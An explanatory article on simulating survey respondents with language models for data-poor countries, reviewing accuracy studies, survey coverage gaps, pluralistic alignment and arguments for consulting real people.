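# Simulated survey respondents for data-poor countries, and their use in setting and auditing AI norms

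## What simulated respondents are and how they could shape AI models

A simulated respondent is a language model (a program trained on text to predict what comes next) that a researcher prompts to answer a survey question as a described person, or to predict that person's answer. Many simulated respondents make up a simulated public, whose answers the researcher presents as the opinion of a country or of the world. Social scientists and market researchers use the method to test questionnaires and estimate opinion cheaply. It also interests people who want AI models to reflect the values of more than a few rich countries, because many other countries are data-poor, meaning they have few or no recent, nationally representative surveys on the question being studied.

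Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023) named the practice silicon sampling in *Out of One, Many*. They rewrote the backgrounds of real respondents to American election surveys as short first-person backstories, then had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, fill in how each person voted. The simulated Republican share was 39.1% for 2012 (40.4% among the real respondents), 43.2% for 2016 (47.7%) and 47.2% for 2020 (41.2%). The largest error was about six points, but the simulated share rose between 2016 and 2020 while the real one fell. They called the match between simulated and real groups "algorithmic fidelity" and did not claim to simulate any particular individual.

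### One simulated interview

Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) print their prompts in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, so a single interview is easy to follow. They built one profile for each of 2,012 Singaporeans who had answered the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey of beliefs. The prompt begins with a scene set in 2020, in which a researcher from a Singapore institute has come to ask what people value in life. The profile follows, with 14 details. It might describe a 52-year-old woman, a citizen, married with two children, who speaks Malay at home, works in sales and is Muslim. The country label (the country's name) is another part of this text. The prompt then gives a question, such as whether immigration has filled important job vacancies in Singapore, and the options disagree (0), hard to say (1) and agree (2). The model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, returns a question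 number and a digit.

Lam and colleagues ran every profile 30 times, for 60,360 simulated interviews. This cost about $300 with all the questions in one prompt and about $600 with the questions split up. Across 27 questions, the simulated averages were off by roughly 0.4 of a standard deviation, which is moderately close, but the spread of answers was much too narrow. On the job-vacancies question, real Singaporeans averaged 1.24 and simulated ones averaged 2.00, which means practically all the simulated respondents agreed in practically every run. When asked whether theft is justifiable, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10, real people averaged 1.33 and simulated people averaged 1.00, the lowest possible score. A simulated respondent gave the same answer as its real counterpart only about 40% of the time.

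Repeated runs are part of the trouble. Running a profile 30 times makes sense if each run is a fresh draw from the answers such a person might give, but often it isn't. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) put American survey questions to GPT-4o 50 times for each pairing of person and question. In 57% of the pairings, the model gave the same answer every time. When they asked it for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it picked 42 in 78% of tries. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, made the problem worse in every model family they could compare.

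A researcher can also skip the role-play and ask the model what percentage of a population would choose each option. In the same American test by Jang and colleagues, this cut the error from 46% to 22%, measured as the share of answers that would have to move to a different option to match the real results. But a predicted percentage has no individuals behind it, so researchers can't cross-tabulate their answers or ask them follow-up questions. Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, combine the two approaches. They give the model a demographic profile and treat the probability it assigns to each option letter as the share of the group that would choose that option.

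*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) compared many configurations of these set-up choices and found that how closely simulated data matched human data depended on the configuration. Some of the best configurations used little or no demographic information, which raises doubts about a method that relies on demographic profiles.

### Measuring accuracy

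Suppose 20% of people in a country agree with a statement and 80% disagree, but a simulation estimates a 50/50 split. Each share is off by 30 percentage points, so the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the gaps regardless of direction, is 30 points.

Many papers report the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead, which is zero when two spreads of answers are identical. To compute it, take the average M of the real spread P and the simulated spread Q, here 35/65, and measure how far each lies from that average:

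JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σ p log₂(p/m)

The two KL terms are 0.078 and 0.068, and their mean is about 0.07. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence ranges from 0 to 1. Jian and colleagues define accuracy as one minus this divergence, so the example would score 0.93 in base 2, even though the estimate turned a four-to-one majority into a tie. Natural logarithms would give a divergence of 0.05 for the same example, so comparing papers requires checking which base each one uses.

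Both measures describe country-level accuracy, meaning how closely simulated averages or shares match those of the country's real respondents. They do not measure individual-level accuracy, which is how well the simulated answers distinguish one person in a country from another. A simulation that reproduced the 20/80 split exactly but assigned the answers at random would still match the real person's answer 68% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8), and one that answered "disagree" for everybody would match 80% of the time. Neither simulation contains any information about who holds which view. Errors in different groups can also cancel out in the national total. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give the example of two equally large groups in which 80% and 20% favour an option. A model that swaps the two figures gets the national total exactly right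 but each group wrong by 60 percentage points.

Simulated respondents can also rank countries correctly but get the percentages wrong. If the real levels of agreement in three countries are 20%, 40% and 60%, and the simulated levels are 50%, 60% and 70%, the order is right and the correlation is perfect, because adding a constant to the figures or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change the correlation. But every estimate is too high, by 20 points on average, and in the middle country a minority has become a majority. Real simulations could plausibly go wrong in this way, because a lot of text compares countries, calling one more religious or more trusting than another, while the exact percentage in a survey also depends on the wording of the question and how people use the answer scale. A ranking may be enough to show where support is strongest, but it can't establish whether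 most people in a country support something.

### Which countries the surveys reach

The real answers in these comparisons come from a few survey programmes. The World Values Survey has completed seven waves across 120 societies, according to Riksbankens Jubileumsfond's *Tracking the Pulse of the People*, but no single wave has covered close to that many. The seventh, from 2017 to 2022, covered 66 countries and territories. The eighth started in January 2024 and was planned to end in 2026, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey*, but Riksbankens Jubileumsfond now expects it to finish by the end of 2028. Researchers who use the last complete wave are therefore using answers that are four to nine years old.

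AI researchers often use a larger file that combines the World Values Survey with the European Values Study. GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* lists 66 countries from the World Values Survey and 36 from the European survey, with ten in both, for a total of 92. AI papers tend to call this file the Integrated Values Survey, but that name strictly belongs to a longer series that runs from 1981 to 2022 and covers 118 countries and territories, according to European Values Study's *New dataset versions*. The European survey adds no African countries, and the only sub-Saharan countries in the 92 are Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe.

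The Gallup World Poll goes much further, reaching more than 150 countries that are home to 98% of the world's adults, according to Gallup's *World Poll Methodology*. In 2025 interviewers used one of its modules to survey 143,459 people in 140 countries and territories, working face to face in 93 of those places, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026). Even small, poor countries get a proper sample. Gallup's *Gambia 2025 Methodology* (2026) describes 1,008 face-to-face interviews, with a sample based on the 2013 census. In some countries the poll leaves out places where interviewers would be at risk, or which they could reach only on foot, by animal or by small boat. It also leaves out people who live in barracks, dormitories and other institutions.

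Afrobarometer, a network of national survey teams, has the most extensive survey record in Africa. It interviewed people in 38 countries in 2024 and 2025 and aims to cover up to 40 in the round that began in July 2026, which would represent almost 80% of the continent's population (Afrobarometer, 2026). It has worked in 45 of Africa's 54 countries since 1999, and the other nine have never taken part.

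A country can appear in all of these programmes and still be data-poor on a given question, since none was designed to find out how an AI model should behave. One-off polls can fill such gaps, but even a poll described as "global" can underrepresent poorer countries. Gallup Pakistan's *End of Year 2025 Global Leaders Approval Rating Focus on Israeli PM* (2026) covers 58 countries, but high-income countries supplied 52% of its sample, while low- and lower-middle-income countries, where about half of humanity lives, supplied 16%.

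A shortage of surveys is also different from a shortage of training text, although the two often coincide because poverty and conflict limit both interviewing and web publishing. Lesotho, Malawi and Mali all took part in Afrobarometer's first round, according to Stellenbosch University's history of the project. *AB25 the first quarter century of giving voice to African citizens* reports that by 2025 Afrobarometer had run more than 270 surveys in over 100 languages, many of which have little presence online. By contrast, developers have enormous amounts of Chinese text to train on, but the World Risk Poll's 2023 and 2025 samples in China came from web panels that people had volunteered to join.

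A shortage of surveys is a reason to want simulated respondents, but if text is also scarce, there is reason to distrust them. Jian and colleagues found that models simulate wealthier countries more accurately. Where no surveys exist, nobody can measure the error. Jang and colleagues concede that even their own better-performing method can't be verified in advance for a new population without real data.

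### From simulated opinion to AI models

Developers who want a model to serve people with conflicting values must decide how it should handle those conflicts. Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to design models that reflect or accommodate people's differing values instead of a single set. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three forms, which Wu and Bodhwani illustrate with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

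Under Overton pluralism (the "Overton window" is the range of ideas the public finds acceptable), the model sets out all the reasonable answers: expand broadly, expand with exemptions, or keep things as they are. Under steerable pluralism, the model can answer faithfully from a chosen perspective, such as one that puts access for people with limited mobility first. Under distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer as often as a particular population does. If residents split 50/30/20 over the three options, the model's answers should split the same way over many runs.

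The three forms of pluralism need different opinion data. For Overton pluralism, it may be enough to know which views have substantial support, and Sorensen and colleagues suggest polling people and setting a minimum threshold. Steerable pluralism needs evidence of what a particular group thinks. Without it, a model steered towards the views of Malawians may produce a stereotype. Distributional pluralism needs the percentage of people who hold each view. This means choosing a population first, and Sorensen and colleagues note that for many open-ended questions it is unclear whether such percentages exist. A model that matches a population's spread of opinion will also repeat its harmful opinions in proportion. Distributional pluralism is the most demanding form but also the most common in country-level work. Among the studies of countries or regions that Wu and Bodhwani classified, ten pursued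 it, seven pursued steerable pluralism and none pursued Overton pluralism.

A simulated public could supply the missing data for two purposes, the first of which is setting a model's norms. Developers might consult it when they write a collective specification, a set of norms for a model's behaviour that draws on public input, or they might turn its opinions into training data. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, used partly simulated training data. They took the real survey answers of 100 people in each of 20 countries and had language models expand them into about 500,000 examples, each with a preferred and a rejected reply. In tests on five countries, training on these examples brought models closer to the country's cultural profile from a separate study, with a mean absolute error up to 27.7% lower than that of strong alternatives. In the PERSONA dataset, which *Reflections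 and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes, both the 1,500 users and their feedback are simulated.

The other use is auditing, in which someone asks a finished model opinion questions and compares its answers with a population's. GlobalOpinionQA, a standard test of this type, relies on real national surveys. Simulated respondents could supply the answers for countries that have no such surveys.

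The same wrong estimate causes different problems in setting norms and in auditing. In the earlier example, 20% of a country agrees with a statement, but the simulation estimates 50%. A developer using that estimate to set norms might train a model to present the two views as equally common there. An auditor using it would pass a model that agrees half the time and mark down a model that agrees 20% of the time, although the second model matches the country.

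## The case for simulating respondents where surveys are scarce

A company that offers a chatbot in Niger has to decide how it discusses contested questions there, whether or not anyone has asked Nigeriens what they think. Without data, its staff will rely on their own impressions. People who favour simulation argue that where there is no survey, even a rough simulation is useful if it improves on those impressions. *Synthetic Policymaking*, which simulated opinion in three Gulf states, concludes that the method can offer "scalable insights on human policy views in underrepresented contexts".

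### Scarcer surveys and cheap simulations

Niger's military government stopped Afrobarometer from surveying the country in the round that ended in 2025, according to Afrobarometer's *Annual Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* (2026). Fighting in Ethiopia and unrest in Sudan prevented nationally representative surveys there. Afrobarometer did survey Burkina Faso, but displacement had skewed the sample so badly that it couldn't be merged with the data from the other 38 countries. The closure of USAID, the American government's aid agency, also "derailed" some of the national organisations that conduct Afrobarometer's interviews.

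The same closure interrupted the Demographic and Health Surveys, which ask households in poorer countries about births, deaths, illness and health care. Interviewers had carried out more than 450 of these surveys in over 90 countries since 1984, according to Abdel Ghany's (2026) *Written evidence* to a British parliamentary committee. The DHS Program says American support ended in February 2025. The cancelled contract, worth about $237 million, was meant to run until 2029. Abdel Ghany reports that the cancellation affected about 60 planned surveys, including surveys already in progress in 25 countries.

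The Gates Foundation then gave $39 million and Bloomberg Philanthropies $4 million. By May 2026, 15 surveys were under way, according to PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026), but the programme is narrower than before and the Gates grant ends in 2028. The programme's surveys had supplied 57% of the data on under-five deaths that the UN used for the least developed countries in its 2024 population estimates.

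Simulated respondents can't replace this programme, because prompting a model won't reveal how many children died in a district last year. But the interruption shows how heavily surveying in poor countries depends on a few donors. Even before it, each country waited about five years between these surveys, according to Our World in Data's *The Demographic and Health Surveys brought crucial data*. Aid budgets are still shrinking. PMNCH's *Global Funding Crisis Deepens* (2026) reports that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, projects a further fall of 6.9% in 2026, the third in a row.

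Interviews are also expensive. The Conway Daily Sun reports that one survey provider charges tens of thousands of dollars to put a ten-minute questionnaire to 1,000 people, or tens of dollars per person. Karanja writes in *The Rising Costs of Labour-Intensive Data Collection in Africa* that the cost of face-to-face and telephone interviewing there has surged since the pandemic. The cancelled American contract came to about $4 million per planned survey, although the programme also provided training and technical support, and its surveys measure much more than opinion.

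By comparison, Lam and colleagues paid between half a cent and one cent per simulated interview in their Singapore study. Interviewing each of their 2,012 profiles once would have cost $10 to $20 and taken less than two hours in the faster of their two set-ups. At these prices, simulation is thousands of times cheaper than the commercial survey.

The half-cent figure excludes the cost of the profiles, which came from real interviews that someone else had paid for. In a data-poor country, a researcher would have to build the profiles from a census, if a recent one exists, or do without them.

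Interviewing itself can be quick. Afrobarometer took from January 2024 to September 2025 to survey 38 countries, but a telephone survey in Zimbabwe with a target of 1,200 people took 12 days, and a national survey in Uganda with a target of 2,400 took 18. Much of the wait for survey data comes before and after the interviews, while teams seek funding, apply for permits and clean the results. Simulation avoids most of that wait.

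### Predicting climate opinion in 125 countries

The best evidence that a cheap estimate can also be accurate comes from *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026). The paper uses a module of the 2021–22 Gallup World Poll, in which interviewers asked 129,902 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, and then what share of other people in their country would do the same. In the average country, respondents underestimated the share willing to give by 28.7 percentage points. Powdthavee and Geiger call this difference the perception gap. It was 12 points in Thailand and 44 in Guinea.

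They asked four models to estimate one number per country, the average guess people there had made about everyone else, rather than to play individual respondents. The simplest prompt named the country but gave no other information about it. The fullest added average age, education, religiosity, income, inequality and temperature, and the percentage of people who had told Gallup they were willing to give 1% of their income (62.2% in Argentina). The predicted perception gap was the real percentage willing to give minus the model's estimate.

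The table shows each model's mean absolute error in percentage points. The last column is the correlation between real and predicted perception gaps when the model had all the inputs.

| Model | Error, country name only | Error, name and real willingness | Error, all inputs | Correlation, all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.6 | 5.4 | 4.6 | 0.77 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.1 | 5.4 | 7.0 | 0.67 |
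| GPT-4o mini | 9.0 | 13.8 | 13.2 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0 | 14.9 | 14.8 | 0.15 |

(The errors for all inputs are averages over repeated random samples of a fifth of the countries, so small differences between that column and the others mean little.)

Claude missed by 4.6 points, about the same as two statistical regressions, which missed by 4.8 and 4.7. This is impressive because the researchers had fitted the regressions to real answers from about 95 countries and tested them on the rest, whereas Claude had no worked examples.

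But Claude did this well only when the prompt included the country's survey figure on willingness. With the country's name alone, its error was 7.6 points, and adding age, income or temperature made little difference. A data-poor country usually has statistics on income and temperature, but it doesn't have the willingness figure, which came from the same Gallup interviews as the answers the models were predicting. An interviewer who asks people whether they would pay could ask them the other question too, so there would be no need to simulate the answers. The real and predicted gaps are also both calculated from the willingness figure, which can raise the correlation between them.

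The 7.6-point error is therefore the more relevant one for a country without surveys, and it's less impressive than it looks. The published fit and errors of the regressions imply that the average guess had a standard deviation of about 9 points across countries. If so, someone who knew the average for all 125 countries and guessed it every time would have missed by about 7 points. Claude did no better when given only a country's name, and an average of neighbouring countries might be more accurate still. Claude did improve on a simple baseline when given the willingness figure, missing by 5.4 points. Subtracting the typical gap of 28.7 points from each country's real willingness would miss by about 7.

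The choice of model mattered more than anything in the prompt. GPT-4o mini did worse when given the real willingness figure, because its predictions tied people's guesses about others too closely to their own willingness. It put the average gap at about 15 points and Gemini put it at about 14, roughly half the real size. When Powdthavee and Geiger tried 24 other questions about climate policy in the United States, the models ranked differently. Llama missed by 3.7 points, Claude by 8.3 and GPT-4o mini by 17.0, while Gemini returned no predictions. Newer models may well do better than these four, but a researcher would still need real survey answers to find out which one to use.

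The models could also have picked up the survey's results in training. The results came out in February 2024, and the training data for Claude and Llama runs to the middle of that year. Powdthavee and Geiger told the models not to use remembered statistics, then checked whether they did anyway by putting poor countries' names on rich countries' data and vice versa. Errors changed by less than a point, which suggests the models were working from the data in the prompt. Gemini also did worst despite having the most recent training data.

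Another of their checks fits this account less well. They replaced the willingness figures with false ones, so that the prompt gave a figure of 15% for a country where most people were willing to pay. Claude's error rose by only 0.8 points, although a model that relied on the figure should have done much worse. Powdthavee and Geiger concede that they can't fully rule out memory. If memory did help, it wouldn't in a country nobody has surveyed, because there would be no result to remember.

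All four models made larger errors in countries with lower incomes and less internet use, a pattern that also appears in several other cross-country studies. Each factor alone accounted for between 8% and 27% of the variation in a model's errors. That leaves much of the variation unexplained, and the errors didn't follow a consistent pattern across continents. Claude did worst in Asia, while Llama's errors were lowest in Europe and Africa. A poor country therefore won't necessarily get a bad estimate. But Claude's average error of 7.6 points includes many rich, well-connected countries, so the typical error in a data-poor country is probably higher.

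### The Gulf states and Chile

*Beyond WEIRD* (Shrestha, Krpan and colleagues, 2025) tested simulated individuals outside the usual Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) samples. The researchers surveyed people in Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and the United States about sustainability, financial literacy and women's employment, then had GPT-4 answer the same questions as people with matching characteristics. On average, the simulated answers were reasonably similar to the real ones in all three countries. Across the full set of questions, however, they tracked the real answers less closely in the two Gulf states than in the United States.

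GPT-4 was also more prone to overestimate support for policies in the United States and to underestimate it in Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, according to Strategy&'s *Generative AI to augment behavioral research*, a summary from the consultancy where several of the researchers work. Comparing countries with the simulation would therefore have made Americans look too supportive relative to Saudis, even though each country's average was roughly right.

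The study also tested interventions meant to change people's behaviour, and they affected simulated participants differently from real ones. Strategy& calls it "premature" to test interventions this way, and *When simulations look right but causal effects go wrong* (2026) similarly reports that models reproduced patterns of answers but got the effects of interventions wrong.

*Synthetic Policymaking* is more encouraging. Its simulated participants from Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Qatar closely matched real ones in which policies they supported and which they preferred. Even a generic description of the country predicted support well. However, every model produced too narrow a spread of answers, and the older GPT-4o consistently beat GPT-5. The results are useful for policymakers in the Gulf. But because all three states are rich and very well connected, the study tests whether simulation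 works outside the West, not whether it works in poorer, less connected countries such as Chad.

*Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas, 2025) uses Chilean data to examine in more detail which questions simulated respondents answer accurately. The researchers started from a 2024 survey in which the Centro de Estudios Públicos, a research centre, interviewed 1,482 people face to face. They built a profile of each person from details such as region, age, education and occupation, and in half the runs added political interest and ideology. They then counted how often the simulated person gave the same answer as the real one.

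The best models matched 94% of respondents on trust in political parties. The 13 models tested matched only 44% to 55% on the state of the national economy, a question with five possible answers. Results were even worse on whether democracy is always preferable to authoritarian rule. Adding people's politics to the profiles didn't reliably help, and it lowered GPT-4o's match rate on the economy question from 49% to 44%.

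Three different models scored exactly 94.0% on that question, each with a precision of 88.3%. Precision here is the share of a model's predictions of each answer that were right, averaged with more weight on common answers. If 94% of people gave the most common answer and a model predicted it for everyone, that prediction would be right 94% of the time and carry 94% of the weight. Its precision would then be 94% of 94%, or 88.4%, almost exactly the reported figure. The scores for trust in Congress, 89.3% with a precision of 79.7%, fit the same pattern.

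So the models apparently gave the same answer for every Chilean, presumably that they don't trust the parties. That answer is correct for nearly everybody, and it would be enough for a developer who only wants to know the prevailing view. But the scores were much lower on questions that divide Chileans, where a simulation would be most informative.

### Whether a rough estimate can replace a survey

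Based on their results, Powdthavee and Geiger see language models as an alternative to costly surveys in rich countries and as a complement to them in underrepresented ones. Where data are scarce, they would treat predictions as provisional and send interviewers to the places where the predictions are most uncertain, so data-poor countries would get more interviews. For now, González-Bustamante and colleagues would use simulated samples only for trial runs and supporting analysis.

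Their caution seems right, because the simulation's errors are larger than a real survey's. Afrobarometer's *Africans experience economic hardship despite signs of recovery* (2026) draws on 50,961 interviews in 38 countries, with a margin of error of two to three points for each country at 95% confidence. This implies an average sampling error of about one point, compared with an average error of 7.6 points for Claude when it is given a country name. Surveys have other faults, such as badly worded questions and people who refuse to take part, but a survey team can calculate its sampling error from the sample design, which nobody can do for a simulation.

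Whether an average error of 7.6 points matters depends on how evenly opinion is divided. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero. If the model estimates that 55% of a country agrees with something, there is about a 30% chance that the true figure is below half. If it estimates 70%, the chance is about 2%. An estimate this rough could help a developer identify a large majority, but not tell which side is ahead when opinion is closely divided. This is optimistic for a poor country, where errors tend to be larger and may all be in the same direction.

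The models in the 125-country study also didn't predict quite what a developer would need. They predicted people's beliefs about other people, on one climate question, while someone writing norms for an AI model would mostly want to know what people themselves think. The models never had to predict people's own willingness to pay. That data came from Gallup's interviews, and the two best models needed it to reach their best performance.

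## The case for asking people instead

Even if a model could predict every Nigerien adult's opinion without error, a company that used the predictions to decide how its chatbot should behave in Niger wouldn't have consulted the people there. Neuman (2026) writes in *Justice After Identity* that people possess "not only opinions but political standing". A government that has a duty to consult a community can't fulfil it by asking a model what the community would say. Neuman calls simulation without voice or accountability "technocratic ventriloquism", although he thinks well-tested simulations could help policymakers anticipate objections.

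Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, make the fullest version of this case. They discuss models that take part in decisions on people's behalf, such as the stand-ins for voters that one project trained on survey data from Brazil's 2022 election. They ask what would be wrong with these stand-ins even if they were accurate. Several of their objections also apply to simulated publics, some more strongly than others.

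### What a correct prediction leaves out

People who speak for themselves can say when a survey has missed what matters to them. Suppose a simulation finds that 70% of a district's farmers want chatbots to refuse questions about pesticide doses. The figure might be right, but the farmers might still think it was a bad question because they really want an answer in their own language. In an interview, they could say so. They could also decline to answer, a right that AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), the rulebook of the main American association of pollsters, guarantees them. Academic studies find that simulated respondents give too few "don't know" answers, according to *AI polls are fake polls*, an article on the forecasting site Silver Bulletin.

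Neuman wants the people a model describes to be able to correct the description and contest how much weight each view gets. Some projects already let people check how they are described. In one that Lazar and Manuali discuss, GPT-4 wrote statements to represent participants' views on abortion policy, and the researchers then showed them the statements. Of these participants, 84% said that theirs captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and the other 16% had a chance to say that it didn't. People who don't know that a simulation describes them have no chance to correct it.

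A prediction also doesn't give anyone authority. Even a correct forecast that a candidate will win 60% of the vote doesn't put her in office. Democratic procedures give people power to act on others' behalf and let voters take it away. They also give the losing side a reason to accept the result, because anyone can understand a majority vote and check the count. Lazar and Manuali argue that a language model's verdict gives losers no such reason, since they can't inspect how the model reached it and another run might come out differently. A count of simulated answers is easier to inspect than a single verdict, but the losers still can't check how the model produced those answers.

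Taking part may have value apart from the information it produces. Citizens who argue and vote develop habits of public life, which they can't do by delegating politics to a model. This is the weakest of the arguments here, because a ten-minute questionnaire about chatbots does very little to develop those habits. Lazar and Manuali concede that equality and authorisation matter much less for chatbots' conversational norms than for the coercive power of the state. That concession looks less safe now that a norm about how ChatGPT discusses elections or vaccines can affect more people than most national laws do. The political theorist Landemore reports in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, a 2026 essay in the magazine Noema, that ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June.

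The remaining argument is about opinions people haven't formed yet. Few people have a settled view on whether a chatbot should alert someone when a user hints at suicide, and many would form one only by hearing what others think. Lazar and Manuali object that stand-ins trained on an initial survey treat people's preferences as fixed, a problem that several rounds of questions could solve. The deeper fault they find is that people lose the chance to change their minds by dealing directly with those who disagree with them.

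*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) describes an example of such a discussion. The organisers recruited Americans through Prolific, an online panel, to develop guidelines for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, wars and vaccines. Participants read a discussion guide, wrote their own proposals and voted on one another's. A language model then drafted policies from the statements that divided people least. Experts refined the drafts, and the public gave reasons for and against them before a final vote. Each of the three runs involved more than 1,500 people, took about two weeks and cost around $10,000, or less than $7 per person. This is far more than the cent or less that Lam and colleagues paid per simulated interview, but it's cheap for a consultation.

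Lazar and Manuali think that seeing an issue from an opponent's side is valuable in itself, and people miss that experience if a model simulates their discussion. They would miss it even if the model could accurately predict where the discussion would end up, which researchers could test by comparing its predictions with the results of real discussions. Ordinary surveys don't provide this experience either. An Afrobarometer interviewer records the opinions people already have and doesn't introduce them to anyone who disagrees. So this is an argument for citizens' assemblies over both surveys and simulations.

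### Simulated answers published as a poll

These arguments became a public dispute in March 2026, beginning with Axios' *Olivia Walton* (2026), an article on maternal health which reported that most people trust their own doctors and nurses. The finding came from Heartland Forward's *Maternal Health Poll* (2026), for which Aaru, a New York start-up, had simulated thousands of Americans. In a New York Times essay, *This Is What Will Ruin Public Opinion Polling for Good*, Weatherby and Recht wrote, "No people were involved in the creation of these opinions." Axios later added a note that Aaru is an AI simulation firm.

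Heartland Forward explained the method at the end of its release, but used the words "poll" and "respondents" throughout. It reported that nearly 60% of respondents, or someone close to them, had experienced complications in pregnancy or childbirth, although the respondents were simulated and had no pregnancies or close relationships. The majorities behind the Axios article were also thin, with 52.6% trusting physicians and 52.1% trusting nurses. If Aaru's estimates were off by three points on average, with errors following a bell curve, there would be about a one-in-four chance that fewer than half of Americans trust physicians.

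The release also put extreme concern about maternal deaths at 51.1% among Black respondents and 28.8% among white ones. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups. *AI polls are fake polls* reports that other research found the opposite problem, such as too little difference between Democrats and Republicans. Nobody had asked Black Americans about their concern, and those reading the release would therefore have no way to tell whether it overstated or understated that concern.

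The poll aggregator 50+1 (2026) responded by refusing to collect simulated polls. It accepts that they may come close to real public opinion, but says a poll requires asking people what they think. Its second reason is that going from 500 simulated respondents to 50,000 adds no information about the public, since all of them come from the same model. The ban also covers mixed samples, such as a poll that combined 373 real respondents with 114 simulated ones.

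In June AAPOR amended its code to define respondents as human beings and to rule out the words "poll" and "survey" for AI-generated data. Researchers may still simulate answers, but they must identify them as simulated and describe how they generated them.

Some people who sell simulations accept this distinction. Ben Warner, who co-founded the simulation company Electric Twin, compared polling and simulation to different tools in a toolbox. In an interview for *It's kind of like magic* (Key, 2026), James He of Artificial Societies, which builds simulated audiences, said he hopes policymakers will consult simulations but thinks they should also talk to the people their policies will affect. By contrast, one of Aaru's founders predicted in 2024 that no traditional poll would exist by the next general election.

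### Whom the human alternatives reach

Few public consultations about AI models have led to a traceable change in one. In 2023, in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project collected principles from about 1,000 ordinary Americans and used them to refine a model. Landemore reports that in some areas this model's answers were less biased than those of the standard model, whose principles Anthropic staff had written. She concludes that public input can improve a model as well as make it more legitimate. However, nobody outside the United States was consulted, and a small internal team again wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, with input from outside experts and the model itself.

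OpenAI consulted more widely and changed its actual rules. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, including Kenya, India and South Africa. About a third lived in the United States, and all of them had to be able to read English. Each participant ranked four possible replies to each of five to 20 prompts and explained the rankings. OpenAI then had a model rank the same replies according to its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The model's rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

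To turn these disagreements into proposed amendments, OpenAI had a researcher read the participants' answers and, separately, had a model search them for patterns. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. OpenAI adopted some of the proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. It never showed the final proposals to the participants, so they had no chance to correct its reading of their answers, which it concedes may not match what they meant.

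The Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues cover more countries. Agnew, the organisation's research director, says they take place every two months and supply the real answers for testing simulated people, in work that includes the Digital Twin Evaluation Framework. The organisation's *Democracy and AI* reports six dialogues in 2025, with more than 10,000 participants in over 70 countries. *The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield and Konya, 2026) lists seven rounds, each with between 971 and 1,280 people from roughly 55 to 65 countries, for a lower total of about 7,500 participants. The organisers recruit online and choose participants for a suitable mix rather than at random.

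The Collective Intelligence Project says that Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes have used the results to test assumptions and decide what to evaluate, but it doesn't name a specific change to any model. Among participants, 58% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives, but agreeing with that isn't the same as giving AI permission to decide.

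Other projects collect people's judgments as training data. The PRISM dataset contains real people's conversations with language models and their ratings of the replies, unlike the simulated PERSONA dataset. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced another dataset, Community Alignment, after showing that models can't learn certain preferences from feedback collected in the usual way. Community Alignment is meant to help developers represent a wider range of preferences, though its creators don't recommend steering models towards every preference people express. These datasets affect a model's behaviour only if a developer trains on them, and the contributors have no say in that decision.

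### The people online panels miss

The obvious reply to all this is that the human alternatives also leave out much of the world. Hadfield, who works at the Collective Intelligence Project, and Konya measured how far the Global Dialogues fall short. Their index compares each group's share of the sample (p) with its share of the world's population (q):

GRI = 1 − ½ Σ |p − q|

A score of 1 means a perfect match. The seven rounds averaged 0.60 by country, so about 40% of participants would have had to live somewhere else for the sample to match the world's population. When the index also separates urban from rural residents, the average falls to 0.42, although a sample of 1,000 could in principle reach 0.95. The match on gender alone is almost perfect.

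Better recruitment would raise these scores without solving the problem for small countries. In a proportional sample of 1,000 people, a country of 20 million would have two or three respondents. Hadfield and Konya point out that a sample can match the population's demographics and still give biased results if the people sampled from each group are unusual. A young woman from rural Malawi who belongs to an online panel probably differs from her neighbours in ways that matter for questions about AI.

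Other surveys about AI have similar gaps. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) compared the public's views on AI development with those of practitioners. Its survey was available only in English and couldn't include people in rural communities with little access to technology. Most respondents were millennial Europeans, and 30% of the members of the public surveyed worked in technology.

These gaps undermine any claim that 1,000 people on the internet speak for humanity, but they are a weak argument for simulation, because the people missing from online panels also write less of the text that models learn from. Neuman notes that marginalised groups may appear in that text mainly through descriptions written by outsiders. Simulating farmers' answers would fill an empty row in a results table without consulting any more farmers.

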